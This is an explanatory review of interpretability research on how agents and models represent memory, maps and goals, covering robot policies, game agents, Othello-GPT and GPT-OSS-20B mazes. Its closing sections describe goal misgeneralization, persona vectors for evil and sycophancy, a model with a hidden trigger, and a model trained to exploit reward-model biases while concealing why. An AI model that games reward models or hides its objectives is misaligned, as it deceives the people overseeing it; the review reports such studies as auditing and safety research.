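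In each new arena, the agents first explored in widening loops around their starting point, then began to travel more directly between patches they had found. Agents without recurrence did much worse, so memory matters in this game. A statistical model of the agents' choices showed that they preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows, and avoided those where they had met more predators. In a later article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) describe this as tracking food patches in working memory. The evidence for this is the agents' choices, as the analysis did not locate a record of each patch in the network's state.

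The researchers did decode position. A linear decoder used the 512 numbers in $h_t$ to estimate the agent's distance and direction from its position some steps earlier or later. It beat chance for up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future. However, the researchers had also trained the network to output the agent's current position relative to the start, with a penalty for the squared error. When they removed this extra objective, the decoder did no better than chance. Learning to survive therefore did not make position decodable, although the extra objective did help agents survive in large arenas.

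The decoder's success may also be weaker evidence of memory than it seems, because an agent's current position alone helps to estimate where it has been and where it will go. An agent at the eastern edge of the arena, for example, must have come from further west and will have to go back that way. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared the decoder with the average distance travelled, which does not rule out the possibility that it relies on current position. Ruling that out would require a baseline probe trained on the current position.

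Recurrent states can also carry plans forward, as the one in the Sokoban network does.

### Why robot policies often do worse with more history

Robot policies usually learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, and more history can make them perform worse. Each action in a demonstration tends to resemble the one before. If a robot arm's action stays the same from one step to the next 95% of the time, a policy that always repeats its last action would be right 95% of the time on the recordings. But it would never move if it started from rest. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) identified this "copycat problem" in several environments. Its remedy worked well when the input was a list of physical quantities but brought no significant gain with images.

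Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, checked whether newer policies still copy. They trained a small network to predict each action from the previous one, then compared its error on expert demonstrations with its error on the policy's own runs:

$$\text{predictability ratio} = \frac{\epsilon_{\text{expert}}}{\epsilon_{\text{policy}}}.$$

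A ratio above 1 means that the policy's actions are easier to predict from its previous actions than the expert's are. Policies that output a single best action had ratios above 1, as expected from the copycat problem. Diffusion policies, which refine random numbers into movements much as π0.5's action expert does, had ratios far below 1. Torne and colleagues conclude that these policies underuse their history. But the ratio doesn't measure use of history directly, because randomness in choosing actions would also make them harder to predict.

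They then trained diffusion policies to output their past actions as well as future ones, which raised success rates considerably. To save computation, they first trained the part of the network that processes images on short histories and then froze it. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) re-examined this method and found that predicting past actions did not always help and that the freezing contributed to the gains. Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, found that freezing did substantial harm. These studies used different networks and tasks, so it isn't clear which result is more general.

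Mark and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data. Even thousands of demonstrations cover only a tiny share of the histories a robot could produce, especially once it starts making mistakes. In one simulated task, the robot had to keep track of how many buttons it had pressed while entering a seven-digit password. The researchers added a training objective that rewarded the network for representing this number correctly. Accuracy improved on new expert demonstrations, so a probe tested only on those recordings would have shown an improvement in memory. But on the robot's own runs, accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and task success fell from 56% to 19%.

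On four tasks with a real robot, policies that saw only the current images succeeded 14.4% of the time on average. Adding evenly spaced past images gave 12.8%. When a separate vision-language model picked out a few important moments, such as the opening of a drawer, the rate rose to 53.6%. On one task, evenly spaced images worked as well when there were enough demonstrations, so a lack of suitable data was at least part of the problem.

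Speed is another reason to leave history out. *CondenseVLA* (2026) cites a measurement from *HAMLET* (2025) in which adding four past frames slowed a VLA by about 35%. It also notes that the extra frames often bring little benefit because neighbouring frames are so similar. Copying remains a concern too. The robot policy in *μVLA* (2026) has a recurrent memory and uses an attention mask to keep past actions out of that memory.

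### Whether robot policies use earlier frames

*Present but Not Remembered* (Liao and Cao, 2026) examined three existing policies that receive past frames. In Octo-Small, which sees two frames at a time, a linear probe explained 39% of the variation in the previous frame's scene. When the researchers subtracted everything the current frame could predict, a probe explained only 2% of what remained, so almost everything recovered about the previous frame could also be predicted from the current one.

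Liao and Cao also overwrote the previous frame's activations with those from another episode. At the first layer, this shifted the action by 0.356 when the current frame was normal and by 0.481 when it was completely black. They conclude from the difference that Octo uses history only as a fallback, but the first shift is about three quarters as large as the second. The previous frame evidently affects the action in normal conditions too, at least when it comes from a different episode and conflicts with the current frame.

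The difference disappeared by layer 6, which Liao and Cao interpret as the point where the policy stops depending on history. Some decline is expected in any transformer, since the useful information may already have reached the positions that produce the action before the later layers. Another policy, CronusVLA, relied on its history less, not more, when the current frame was black. Overwriting its history also moved its actions towards those of the other episode, so the results for Octo do not hold for robot policies in general.

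Most of these frame pairs did not require memory. Only 3 of 250 possibly included something that was visible earlier but hidden in the current frame. *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy for tasks that do require memory. On several benchmarks, the policy receives up to 60 seconds of video at two frames per second and describes its current sub-task in a sentence before acting. In one task, it has to remember which cover a red block is under. When the researchers masked the part of the video that showed the block being covered, the policy chose the wrong cover. When they inserted video from another run, it chose the cover shown there. Masking irrelevant parts made no difference.

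In a counting task, masking one completed pick-and-place movement changed the policy's description from "the fourth time" to "the third time", and the robot made one pick too many. Yin and colleagues show these effects in individual cases, not as success rates over many trials, but changing specific evidence did produce specific changes in behaviour.

A policy can also depend on its history but draw the wrong information from it. Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, tested a policy that stores 32 frames, spaced evenly over the episode and labelled with their times. Its task was to pick up and put down a cube a given number of times and then press a button. Two five-second pauses, during which nothing moved, cut success from 47 to 16 out of 50 episodes. In nearly all the failures, the robot pressed the button too early, as if it had counted the pauses as work. When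 the robot paused but those frames were kept out of its memory, success returned almost to its original level.

Elapsed time alone predicts the number of completed repetitions with 89% accuracy in the demonstrations, so the policy could perform well in training without counting much. Zhang and An confirmed that it relied on elapsed time by changing only the time labels. When the labels advanced 1.5 times as fast, the robot stopped early, and when they advanced at half speed, it did extra repetitions. A version trained without time labels succeeded in only 21 of 50 episodes with pauses, because frames from the pauses still took up places in its memory.

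SimpleMemVLA was less vulnerable. The pauses lowered its success only from 50 to 47, but rolling the robot's wrist back and forth for the same length of time lowered it to 38. Its memory does record specific events, but it sometimes also counts movement alone as progress.

### How language models copy and look things up

Language models also repeat parts of their input, and in text this is often correct. The best-known mechanism is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Suppose that a story has mentioned "Captain Ravel" and the model has just received the word "Captain" again:

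1. At the first "Ravel", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous word and adds the information that this word follows "Captain".
2. At the second "Captain", an induction head in a later layer searches for a position with exactly that information, and finds "Ravel".
3. The head's output raises the score of "Ravel" as the next word.

To find induction heads, researchers give a model a random sequence twice, so that knowledge of the language doesn't help it predict the second half. Olsson and colleagues showed by ablation that these heads matter in small models, but much of their evidence for large models was correlational.

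VPT's head 0.9 resembles the head in step 1, since it usually attends to the previous frame. Nobody has shown that a later head uses its output to find a match. The test with 1,000 identical frames couldn't have shown this, because it contained no sequence to continue. A closer equivalent would be to show VPT a random sequence of 50 different frames twice and check whether, on the second pass, any head attends to the frame that followed the current one on the first pass.

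High attention does not always mean that a head has found something useful. A head computes its weights from a query $q_t$ at the current position and keys $k_i$ at the available positions:

$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{e^{q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors. The weights always add up to 1, even if no earlier position is relevant. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), Xiao and colleagues found that language models put much of this spare attention on the first few tokens, regardless of what those tokens are. The paper calls these tokens attention sinks. When the window moved on and the first tokens dropped out, the models' predictions became much worse. Keeping the first four tokens prevented this. Replacing them with line breaks worked nearly as well, so the models needed the positions rather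 than the words in them.

Retrieval heads are different because the content they attend to ends up in the output. Wu and colleagues introduced them in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024). As *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) explains, the search starts with a sentence, the "needle", at a random place in a long and unrelated text. The model has to answer a question by reproducing the needle. A head gets credit for each token that the model produces while the head's strongest attention is on that same token in the needle:

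$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{\text{needle tokens copied by the head}}{\text{all needle tokens}}.$$

Heads that score above a chosen threshold for verbatim copying count as retrieval heads. They make up less than 5% of all heads, according to *DySCO* (2026). *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) notes that removing them makes recall from long texts collapse. Wu and colleagues found that removing other heads at random did little harm. Because verbatim copying is a narrow test, *DySCO* uses a newer method that identifies heads whose attention goes from a question to the relevant part of a realistic text, whether or not the model repeats its words.

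### Are key frames like retrieved tokens?

The newer, question-based kind of retrieval head is the better comparison for a VPT head that attends to the moment a block broke. The VPT head does look like a language-model head that attends to a needle. But VPT can't copy a frame into its output, so it would have to extract a fact from the frame, such as the stage of the task, and use it to choose an action.

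Key frames could also be attention sinks, which receive spare attention because they stand out. Head 0.1 attended to the inserted inventory screen for most of the time the screen was in the window, which would be expected whether the screen provided important information or was a sink. Replacing it with an equally conspicuous frame with different content should hardly affect the agent's actions if it was a sink, but should change them in a predictable way if it was a source of information.

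To establish that VPT retrieves information from key frames, researchers would need to keep the current frame fixed and replace a key frame with one from a different stage of the task. The action probabilities should then shift towards that stage, and replacing an ordinary frame of the same age should have much less effect. They would also have to block the relevant heads' attention to the key frame and see the shift disappear. Existing work covers these steps unevenly:

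| Test | Retrieval heads in language models | VPT's key frames | SimpleMemVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads attend to a particular earlier item | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Changing the item changes the output to match | Yes | Not tested | Yes, in individual cases |
| Irrelevant changes have little effect | Yes | Not tested | Yes, in individual cases |
| Disabling the heads removes the effect | Yes, recall collapses | Not tested | Not tested |

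Liao and Cao blocked attention to the past in Octo, but they did so in all heads at once and for the previous frame rather than a distant key frame. These experiments give no evidence that visual input prevents retrieval. SimpleMemVLA uses a specific event from about 25 seconds earlier, and fails when its window is too short to include it. VPT's window is shorter than that, so its key frames cannot supply information from minutes ago, while a language model's retrieval head can supply a sentence from many pages back.

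## What probes recover about the surroundings

A network that retains earlier input could combine it into a map of where things are, including things that are not in its current input. Researchers look for such maps by training probes to predict what is on each square of a board or where an object is in a room.

### Othello boards from lists of moves

The best-known map found in a language model is of a game board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT on 20 million random games of Othello, which is played with black and white discs on an 8×8 board. The model received only lists of moves, never the rules or a picture of the board, but 99.99% of its top predicted moves were legal. Linear probes for whether a square was black, white or empty were wrong at least 20% of the time, compared with about 27% on a network with random weights. Non-linear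 probes, which have an extra layer, were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got linear probes to work by changing the labels. Instead of black or white, their probes predicted whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. To see why, let $m = 1$ if the disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it doesn't, and let $p = 1$ if Black is about to move and $-1$ if White is. The disc is black when

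$$m \cdot p = 1.$$

No weighted sum of $m$ and $p$ gives this product, so a linear probe can't recover the colour even if the network stores $m$ perfectly. The 75% fits this explanation, because about 53% of the squares in the data are empty, and a probe that classified all of those correctly and the colour of the rest at chance would score about 77%.

Both teams then edited the activations to change one disc on the decoded board. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, so its internal board representation affects its output. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) recovered the board layout from seven language models trained on Othello, with up to 99% accuracy.

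### Where a network keeps its map

Because a convolutional network's activations keep the layout of the scene, a probe can use the same weights everywhere:

$$\text{score}_c(x,y) = w_c^\top h_{x,y} + b_c,$$

where $c$ is a possible label and $h_{x,y}$ contains the activations at one square. This is why 160 weights were enough for the Sokoban probes. Othello-GPT has no such grid. A single vector $h$ of 512 numbers has to describe the whole board, so the probe needs separate weights for each square:

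$$\text{score}_c(x,y) = w_{c,x,y}^\top h + b_{c,x,y}.$$

With 64 squares and three labels, the probe has 98,304 weights. A probe this large can fit accidental patterns more easily, so tests on new games and on untrained networks matter more.

How much a spatial map reveals also depends on the network. A convolutional network has a spatial layout even with random weights, so finding a box represented at its own square is hardly surprising. Finding something the input doesn't show there, such as where the box will go next, is more informative. Othello-GPT received only moves, so finding a board layout in it is informative in itself. Leela has one position per square, so it is closer to the convolutional case.

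### GPT-OSS-20B in a text grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for an internal map in GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They gave it mazes as text, with one token per square, and asked for one step at a time towards a goal. The mazes ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from open floor to dense walls. The text showed the whole maze, so the model did not need to explore or remember. 97.3% of its steps were optimal on the smallest mazes and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference.

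A useless key sometimes distracted the model. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its steps were non-optimal, but 75% of those went towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, it took the one with the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. However, the prompt could also account for the detours, because it explained how keys work and stressed that the agent must pick one up before opening a door.

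To look for a map, the researchers took activations from the last three tokens before the reasoning. These are formatting markers, the same in every prompt, so any information about the maze must have reached them through attention. Each probe received an activation vector together with the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether that square was wall, open floor, the agent or the goal. On their conference poster, Arghal and colleagues give these accuracies:

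| Maze | Non-linear probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 72.4% | 20.3% |
| 9×9 | 69.4% | 28.7% |
| 11×11 | 74.7% | 31.6% |
| 13×13 | 70.7% | 27.6% |
| 15×15 | 69.0% | 39.1% |

The non-linear probe's map is coarse. Its top prediction for the agent's or goal's square was correct about 80% of the time on 7×7 mazes, but only 20% to 52% of the time on larger ones. Even on the largest mazes, it was off by less than two squares on average. The probe also marked many squares around the goal as the goal, so only 7% to 30% of its goal labels were correct.

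Some of this blur probably comes from the probe's training. The researchers repeated examples of rare labels until every label was equally common, but a real maze has only one goal, so a probe trained this way will report too many goals. The overall accuracy is also hard to judge, because they report no probe given only the coordinates. The example mazes in the prompt have walls around the edge. If all the mazes do, a non-linear probe could identify 24 of the 49 squares in a 7×7 maze as walls from their coordinates alone.

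### Is this map linear?

Arghal and colleagues conclude from the gap between the probes that the model encodes the map non-linearly. But their linear probe had little chance of reading a map in any format. Its score for "goal" at a square has the form

$$s(x,y) = w^\top h + ux + vy + b,$$

and the difference between two squares is

$$s(x_1,y_1) - s(x_2,y_2) = u(x_1-x_2) + v(y_1-y_2).$$

The activations $h$ cancel out, so the probe's score rises in the same direction across the maze wherever the goal is. This linear probe would do badly even if $h$ contained the goal's coordinates as two plain numbers, because only a non-linear probe can compare them with $x$ and $y$.

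A linear probe with separate outputs for each square avoids the problem. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained one on the same model in *Represented but Not Used*. In their 5×5 grids, the model saw only the squares next to it, and the prompt kept a record of those it had already seen. The probe classified each square as free, blocked or not yet seen. It was right for 96.3% of squares and recovered the whole map in 72.2% of cases. Guessing the most common label for each square gave about 61% and 0%. GPT-OSS-20B can therefore store a small map linearly, though its maps of larger mazes may still be blurred.

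An accurate map did not guarantee good navigation. Luo and colleagues recovered the whole map from another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, in 79.7% of cases, but the model reached the goal in only 12.6% of episodes.

It is also unclear whether GPT-OSS-20B acts on the map that the probes recovered. Arghal and colleagues worked out the best steps on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the steps that were non-optimal in the real maze were optimal on the decoded map, which they take as evidence that the model was following an inaccurate map. But if the model were following the decoded map, more of its steps should be optimal on that map than in the real maze. On 11×11 mazes, 77.3% were optimal on the decoded map and 84.1% in the real maze. The fit improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes it easier for any step to count as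 optimal.

They then tried activation patching, using donor activations from a maze in which the agent or the goal stood elsewhere. Patching one layer never changed the chosen step in 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once did change it, either at the maze tokens or just before the answer. A single-layer patch leaves information about the original maze in the other layers, where it can still affect later tokens, so these failures don't show that the model doesn't use its map. The successful Othello edits also changed several layers.

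### What written reasoning changes

After the model had written its reasoning, the probe's accuracy in recovering the map fell from 75% to 60%, and the share of agent squares it found fell from 85% to 55%.

Arghal and colleagues also trained small transformers to predict the model's next ten steps from its activations. These decoders predicted all ten steps at once, so they couldn't build a plan from their own earlier predictions. The best one predicted the next step correctly 41.5% of the time using activations from before the reasoning, and 66.5% using those from after it. For sequences of five or more steps, the activations from before the reasoning gave better results, with all of the first five steps correct in 7.3% of cases. The researchers conclude that reasoning shifts the activations away from the surroundings and longer plans, towards the next action.

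The result for longer plans is weak. In a test set of 300 runs, 7.3% is only 22 runs. Choosing randomly among four directions would give five correct steps 0.1% of the time, but a stronger baseline would come closer. A decoder given only the two directions that led towards the goal, and guessing between them, would get all five steps right about 3% of the time in an open maze.

The evidence for a shift towards the next action is stronger, but it covers only a few tokens. The model has usually chosen a step by the end of its reasoning, so 66.5% is well short of what it has already decided. It can also still attend to the text of the maze, so it may still have the information even if the map at these tokens is poorer.

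### Maps in the memory of agents without sight

The clearest map found in a navigation agent comes from a blind one. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train recurrent networks to reach a given point in digital copies of real houses. At each step, the agent received its own position and heading and the coordinates of the goal. It had no camera or touch sensor, so it could detect a wall only when it failed to move. It still reached the goal in 95% of attempts in new houses, often by following walls, but it almost never succeeded without memory.

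The researchers trained a separate network, the decoder, to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, for places within 2.5 metres of its path. They scored each plan by dividing the area where the predicted and true free space overlapped by the total area the two covered. The average was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for plans drawn from the memory of an untrained network that had followed the same path. The plans are rough, and some of what they show reflects what the decoder had learned about houses. When the agent had walked along one wall, for example, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. But the decoder for the untrained network could learn the same regularities, so they don't explain the gap.

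Wijmans and colleagues also copied the final memory into a second agent, which they had trained to use such memories, and sent it from the same start to the same goal. The second agent took shortcuts past the first agent's detours. It scored 85.0% on a measure of efficiency where 100% means always taking the shortest path, while the first agent had scored 62.9%. A fairer comparison is with a second agent that started with an empty memory, which scored about 13 points lower than the one with the copied memory. The copied memory was just as useful for the way back, so it held more than a list of moves to repeat. It also preserved detours less well than the rest of the path, since decoders that estimated the agent's past positions made larger errors on detours.

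The researchers found no conclusive evidence of a map in agents given a depth camera. They suspect that sight lets an agent solve the task in simpler ways. This fits the Othello results, in which the model also had to reconstruct a layout that its input did not show.

Training also affects how a model represents its surroundings. Baumgartner (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained GPT-2 models on walks through grids. A model trained on random walks developed a map-like coordinate system, while models trained to produce shortest paths relied on the path taken so far.

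### Objects and movement in OpenVLA

OpenVLA, a robot policy with 7 billion parameters built on Llama 2, receives a camera image at every step. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to read facts such as whether a bowl was on a plate or in the gripper. Accuracy was above 90% in most layers. They tested the probes on separate episodes and removed labels that were true in less than 1% or more than 99% of frames. A label that is true in 5% of frames would still be included, and a probe that always answers "no" would score 95% on it. Apart from two bowls, the objects also stood in the same places in all ten tasks, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge made probing easier.

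Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, considered the current scene too easy a target because the image already shows it. They asked instead whether activations could predict how the scene would change over the next $K$ steps:

$$\Delta e = e_{t+K} - e_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the network's initial encoding of the image, averaged over all parts of the picture. On four sets of simulated tasks, the best probes explained 9% to 18% of the variation for the next step and 52% to 67% for 30 steps ahead. Baseline probes on $e_t$ alone did worse in every case. In an early version of OpenVLA with less training, the activations did not consistently beat the baseline.

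Molinari and colleagues call this a world model, but a policy's activations also contain information about its next movement. If the arm is about to move left, a probe could predict much of the change in the image from that alone. A stronger test would keep the scene fixed, vary the action and check whether the predicted change follows. The averaging may also have put the baseline at a disadvantage because it discards much of the information about where things are, whereas the network can combine information from different parts of the image before the averaging.

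Their non-linear probes never did significantly better than their linear ones, though 400 episodes may have been too few to train the larger probes well. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), linear probes on four robot policies also did well, explaining 81% to 100% of the variation in the gripper's position and 53% to 99% of the variation in its orientation. As in Othello, the result may depend on the choice of label. Angles of 179° and −179° are almost the same orientation, but a weighted sum can't easily jump from one number to the other. Using the sine and cosine of the angle as labels avoids this jump. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) argues for features with several dimensions instead of single directions, noting that most interpretability work on VLAs assumes linear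 features, with mixed success.

A policy may not use the information that such probes recover. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) could decode which object an instruction named from policies that usually picked up a different object.

A VLA may keep information about an object outside the matching part of the image. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) varied the positions of the arm and the target object separately, so that neither position revealed the other, and tested its probes on houses left out of training. The probes read the target's position best from the instruction tokens, and the gripper's position best from other non-image tokens, such as the short labels that introduce each camera image. A probe restricted to image tokens could therefore miss much of what the policy represents about its surroundings.

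## How goals are represented in game agents and language models

Two agents with equally accurate maps of the same maze can head for different squares, so an agent's map of its surroundings does not determine where it will go. If an agent has an explicit representation of its goal, some activations should differ when it pursues another goal in the same scene, and editing those activations should change what it pursues, but few studies have shown both.

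### A maze network that goes for cheese or for a corner

During the maze network's training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 squares at the top right corner. Going to the cheese and going to the corner earned nearly the same reward, so training gave the network little reason to prefer either. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network still found its way through the maze, but it sometimes went past the cheese to the corner. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those it was trained in.

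Mini and colleagues analysed 5,239 runs in mazes with a "decision square", where the agent had to choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Predictions based on these distances made over a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese".

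The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the agent's choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. An agent that planned its route would have no use for the straight-line distance, since a wall can put nearby cheese many steps away. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese close by triggers the agent to pursue it. They found mostly the same pattern in over a dozen other networks, which were trained with the cheese confined to larger or smaller areas.

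### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues compared these grids for the same maze with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels whose high values moved with the cheese.

The researchers tested the 11 channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze, the donor. If the channels matter only because they encode where the cheese is, a donor with cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the preferred action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the donor's cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The changes in the same-place cases mean that the channels also affect behaviour in some other way. Cheese in a different place often calls for the same next step, so 40%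 is a larger effect than it may seem.

Next, the researchers set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they took the path from the start to each square and computed the geometric mean of the action probabilities along it:

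$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/n},$$

where $s_i$ is the agent's position at step $i$ and $a_i$ is the action that follows the path. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These numbers look high, but an agent that followed a ten-step path with probability 0.647 at each step would complete it without a detour only 1.3% of the time. Real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. The edits also worked less well in larger mazes and for squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

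Mini and colleagues call these channels a goal representation, but the channels could equally be part of the network's perception. Editing channel 55 has much the same effect as moving the cheese, including when the edit fails. When the donor's cheese was far from the top right corner, the agent ignored it, as it often ignores real cheese that far from the corner. The channels therefore provide the position of a possible target, and something else in the network decides between that target and the corner. Mini and colleagues did not find channels for the corner, though they could shift the choice with steering vectors computed from differences between mazes.

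### Goals in the weights of a Craftax agent

In *Searching for Goals*, Bush (2025) looked for a goal representation in the Craftax agent. Craftax rewards an agent the first time it completes each of a long list of achievements, so the agent has to pursue different goals at different times. Probes for its next goal did no better than the baseline, and steering with the probes' weights did not make the agent pursue other goals.

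An agent with an explicit goal would work in two stages, first choosing a goal $g$ and then acting according to

$$\pi(a \mid o, g).$$

If the network stores the goal $g$ in its activations, replacing "find iron" with "hunt cows" there should make the agent hunt cows. The failure of steering counts against the goal being stored this way. The probe result adds little, because the baseline can do well from the scene alone, whether or not the network also stores the goal.

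Bush had more success with the agent's weights:

1. He trained a copy of the agent further with a different reward, for example only for killing cows. A penalty discouraged large changes to the weights.
2. He ranked the weights by how much they had changed, and copied only the most-changed ones into the original agent.
3. He measured how much of the new reward this agent earned over 1,000 episodes.

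Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the fully retrained agent's 5 million weights into the original agent made it just as good at the new task. Copying 1% of the weights was enough to switch it to hunting cows, making torches or building bridges across water. So few weights were enough partly because training included a penalty that favored concentrating the change in a small number of them.

A network can behave this way without representing a current goal at all. Its score for an action could be a sum of separate reactions:

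$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(o, a).$$

One reaction $r_k$ might be to hit a cow that is within reach, and the network's weights fix its strength $w_k$. Raising $w_k$ produces an agent that hunts cows wherever it sees them. But no activation encodes "the goal is now cows", so there is nothing for a probe to find or a steering vector to change. Bush favours this explanation and describes the agent as having reflexes tied to particular goals. He found no common set of weights that could redirect it to an arbitrary goal.

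He calls the evidence from the weights inconclusive. The copied weights might instead write "cows" into a goal representation that the probes missed. Running the original and altered agents on the same observations and subtracting their activations could help settle this. If steering the original agent with the difference made it hunt cows, the agent would have a goal representation after all.

### The villager under the leaves

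For VPT, researchers have only behavioural evidence. Jucys and colleagues suspected that VPT might recognise trees by misleading cues, and first looked for villagers standing under leaves in ordinary Minecraft villages. VPT sometimes attacked these villagers but stopped when they ran away. The researchers then enclosed a villager in brown clothes with four invisible blocks and placed leaves and logs overhead. VPT punched the villager to death in roughly 30% of episodes. Killing a villager takes about 20 punches, so the deaths did not result from stray blows. In one recorded episode, VPT punched the villager for a few seconds, then looked up and started punching the logs.

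Jucys and colleagues present this as goal misgeneralization, but they also say that VPT mistakes the villager for a tree trunk. That would be a recognition error, and the goal of collecting wood would be unchanged. The maze network is a clearer example of goal misgeneralization, because its channels locate the cheese correctly and the network still goes to the corner.

Nobody has found activations in VPT that represent a trunk, or wood as a goal. If a feature that responds to trunks also responded to the villager, and removing it stopped the attacks, then VPT would probably be attacking because it mistakes the villager for a trunk. Alternatively, VPT might simply hit anything upright under leaves. The saliency maps don't show which explanation is correct. They put slightly more weight on the tree when a real tree and the villager are both in view.

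The 30% figure also comes from one trained network in a contrived scene. Jucys and colleagues expect that copies trained from different random starting weights might treat the villager differently. They easily got another agent, STEVE-1, to chop at village houses, but STEVE-1 was built from VPT, so it is hardly independent evidence.

### Persona vectors

Researchers who study language models have mostly looked for traits, not targets. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 for three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. As Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe it, researchers prompt the model to show the trait and then to show its opposite.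 A second model discards answers that are incoherent or don't fit the prompt. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations over the remaining answers:

$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}.$$

Much of the interest in persona vectors comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that persona vectors predict and control such shifts. It suggests that training can more easily shift the whole model in an "evil" direction it already has than teach it to write only insecure code. OpenAI found that features for misaligned personas distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), a model with a hidden trigger behaved in an evil way only when the trigger was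 present, and its activation along the evil vector rose sharply at the same time.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues investigated when these directions form, using 17 saved versions of OLMo-3 from different points in its pretraining. A model at this stage can't follow instructions about its own character, so they had it continue stories about someone called Alex, who "operates with intent to cause harm" or does the opposite. Directions extracted after only 0.22% of pretraining changed the behaviour of the finished chat model when the researchers added them to its activations. They did so despite being rather different from the final directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The evil trait levelled off early, while the humour trait had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

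The directions therefore come from learning to predict text, before anyone trains the model to be an assistant. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) extended the method to 53 traits. A trait's direction also seems to depend on the character the model is playing. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted vectors for the same traits while the model played different characters, and the vectors for a single trait differed between characters.

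A trait also differs somewhat from a goal, because it describes how a model behaves across many situations rather than an outcome that the model works towards and would stop at, such as reaching the cheese. For example, a model with the evil trait might advise someone who finds a neighbour's lost wallet to keep the cash and return the wallet empty.

### Models with a hidden objective

Some researchers train a secret objective into a language model and then test whether others can find it. In the best-known example, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study described 52 supposed biases of reward models, the networks that score answers during reinforcement learning from human feedback. One supposed bias was giving recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate. Further training taught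 the model to act on most of the biases and to conceal why.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated this with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The resulting model also exploited five biases left out of this further training. This suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models, although its training documents had described all the biases.

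They then analysed the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites them as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. One feature was active when the model added a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. It was also active on the documents about the Oxford study. These behaviours have little in common except that reward models supposedly prefer them, so the feature is a good candidate for a representation of the objective.

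However, the evidence is only correlational, and in the original Llama model the same feature responded to chemistry and other technical subjects. Removing the feature from the trained model would show whether the behaviours depend on it. Sheshadri and colleagues are also unsure whether finding this feature would have led an auditor to the objective.

### Descriptions of activations in words

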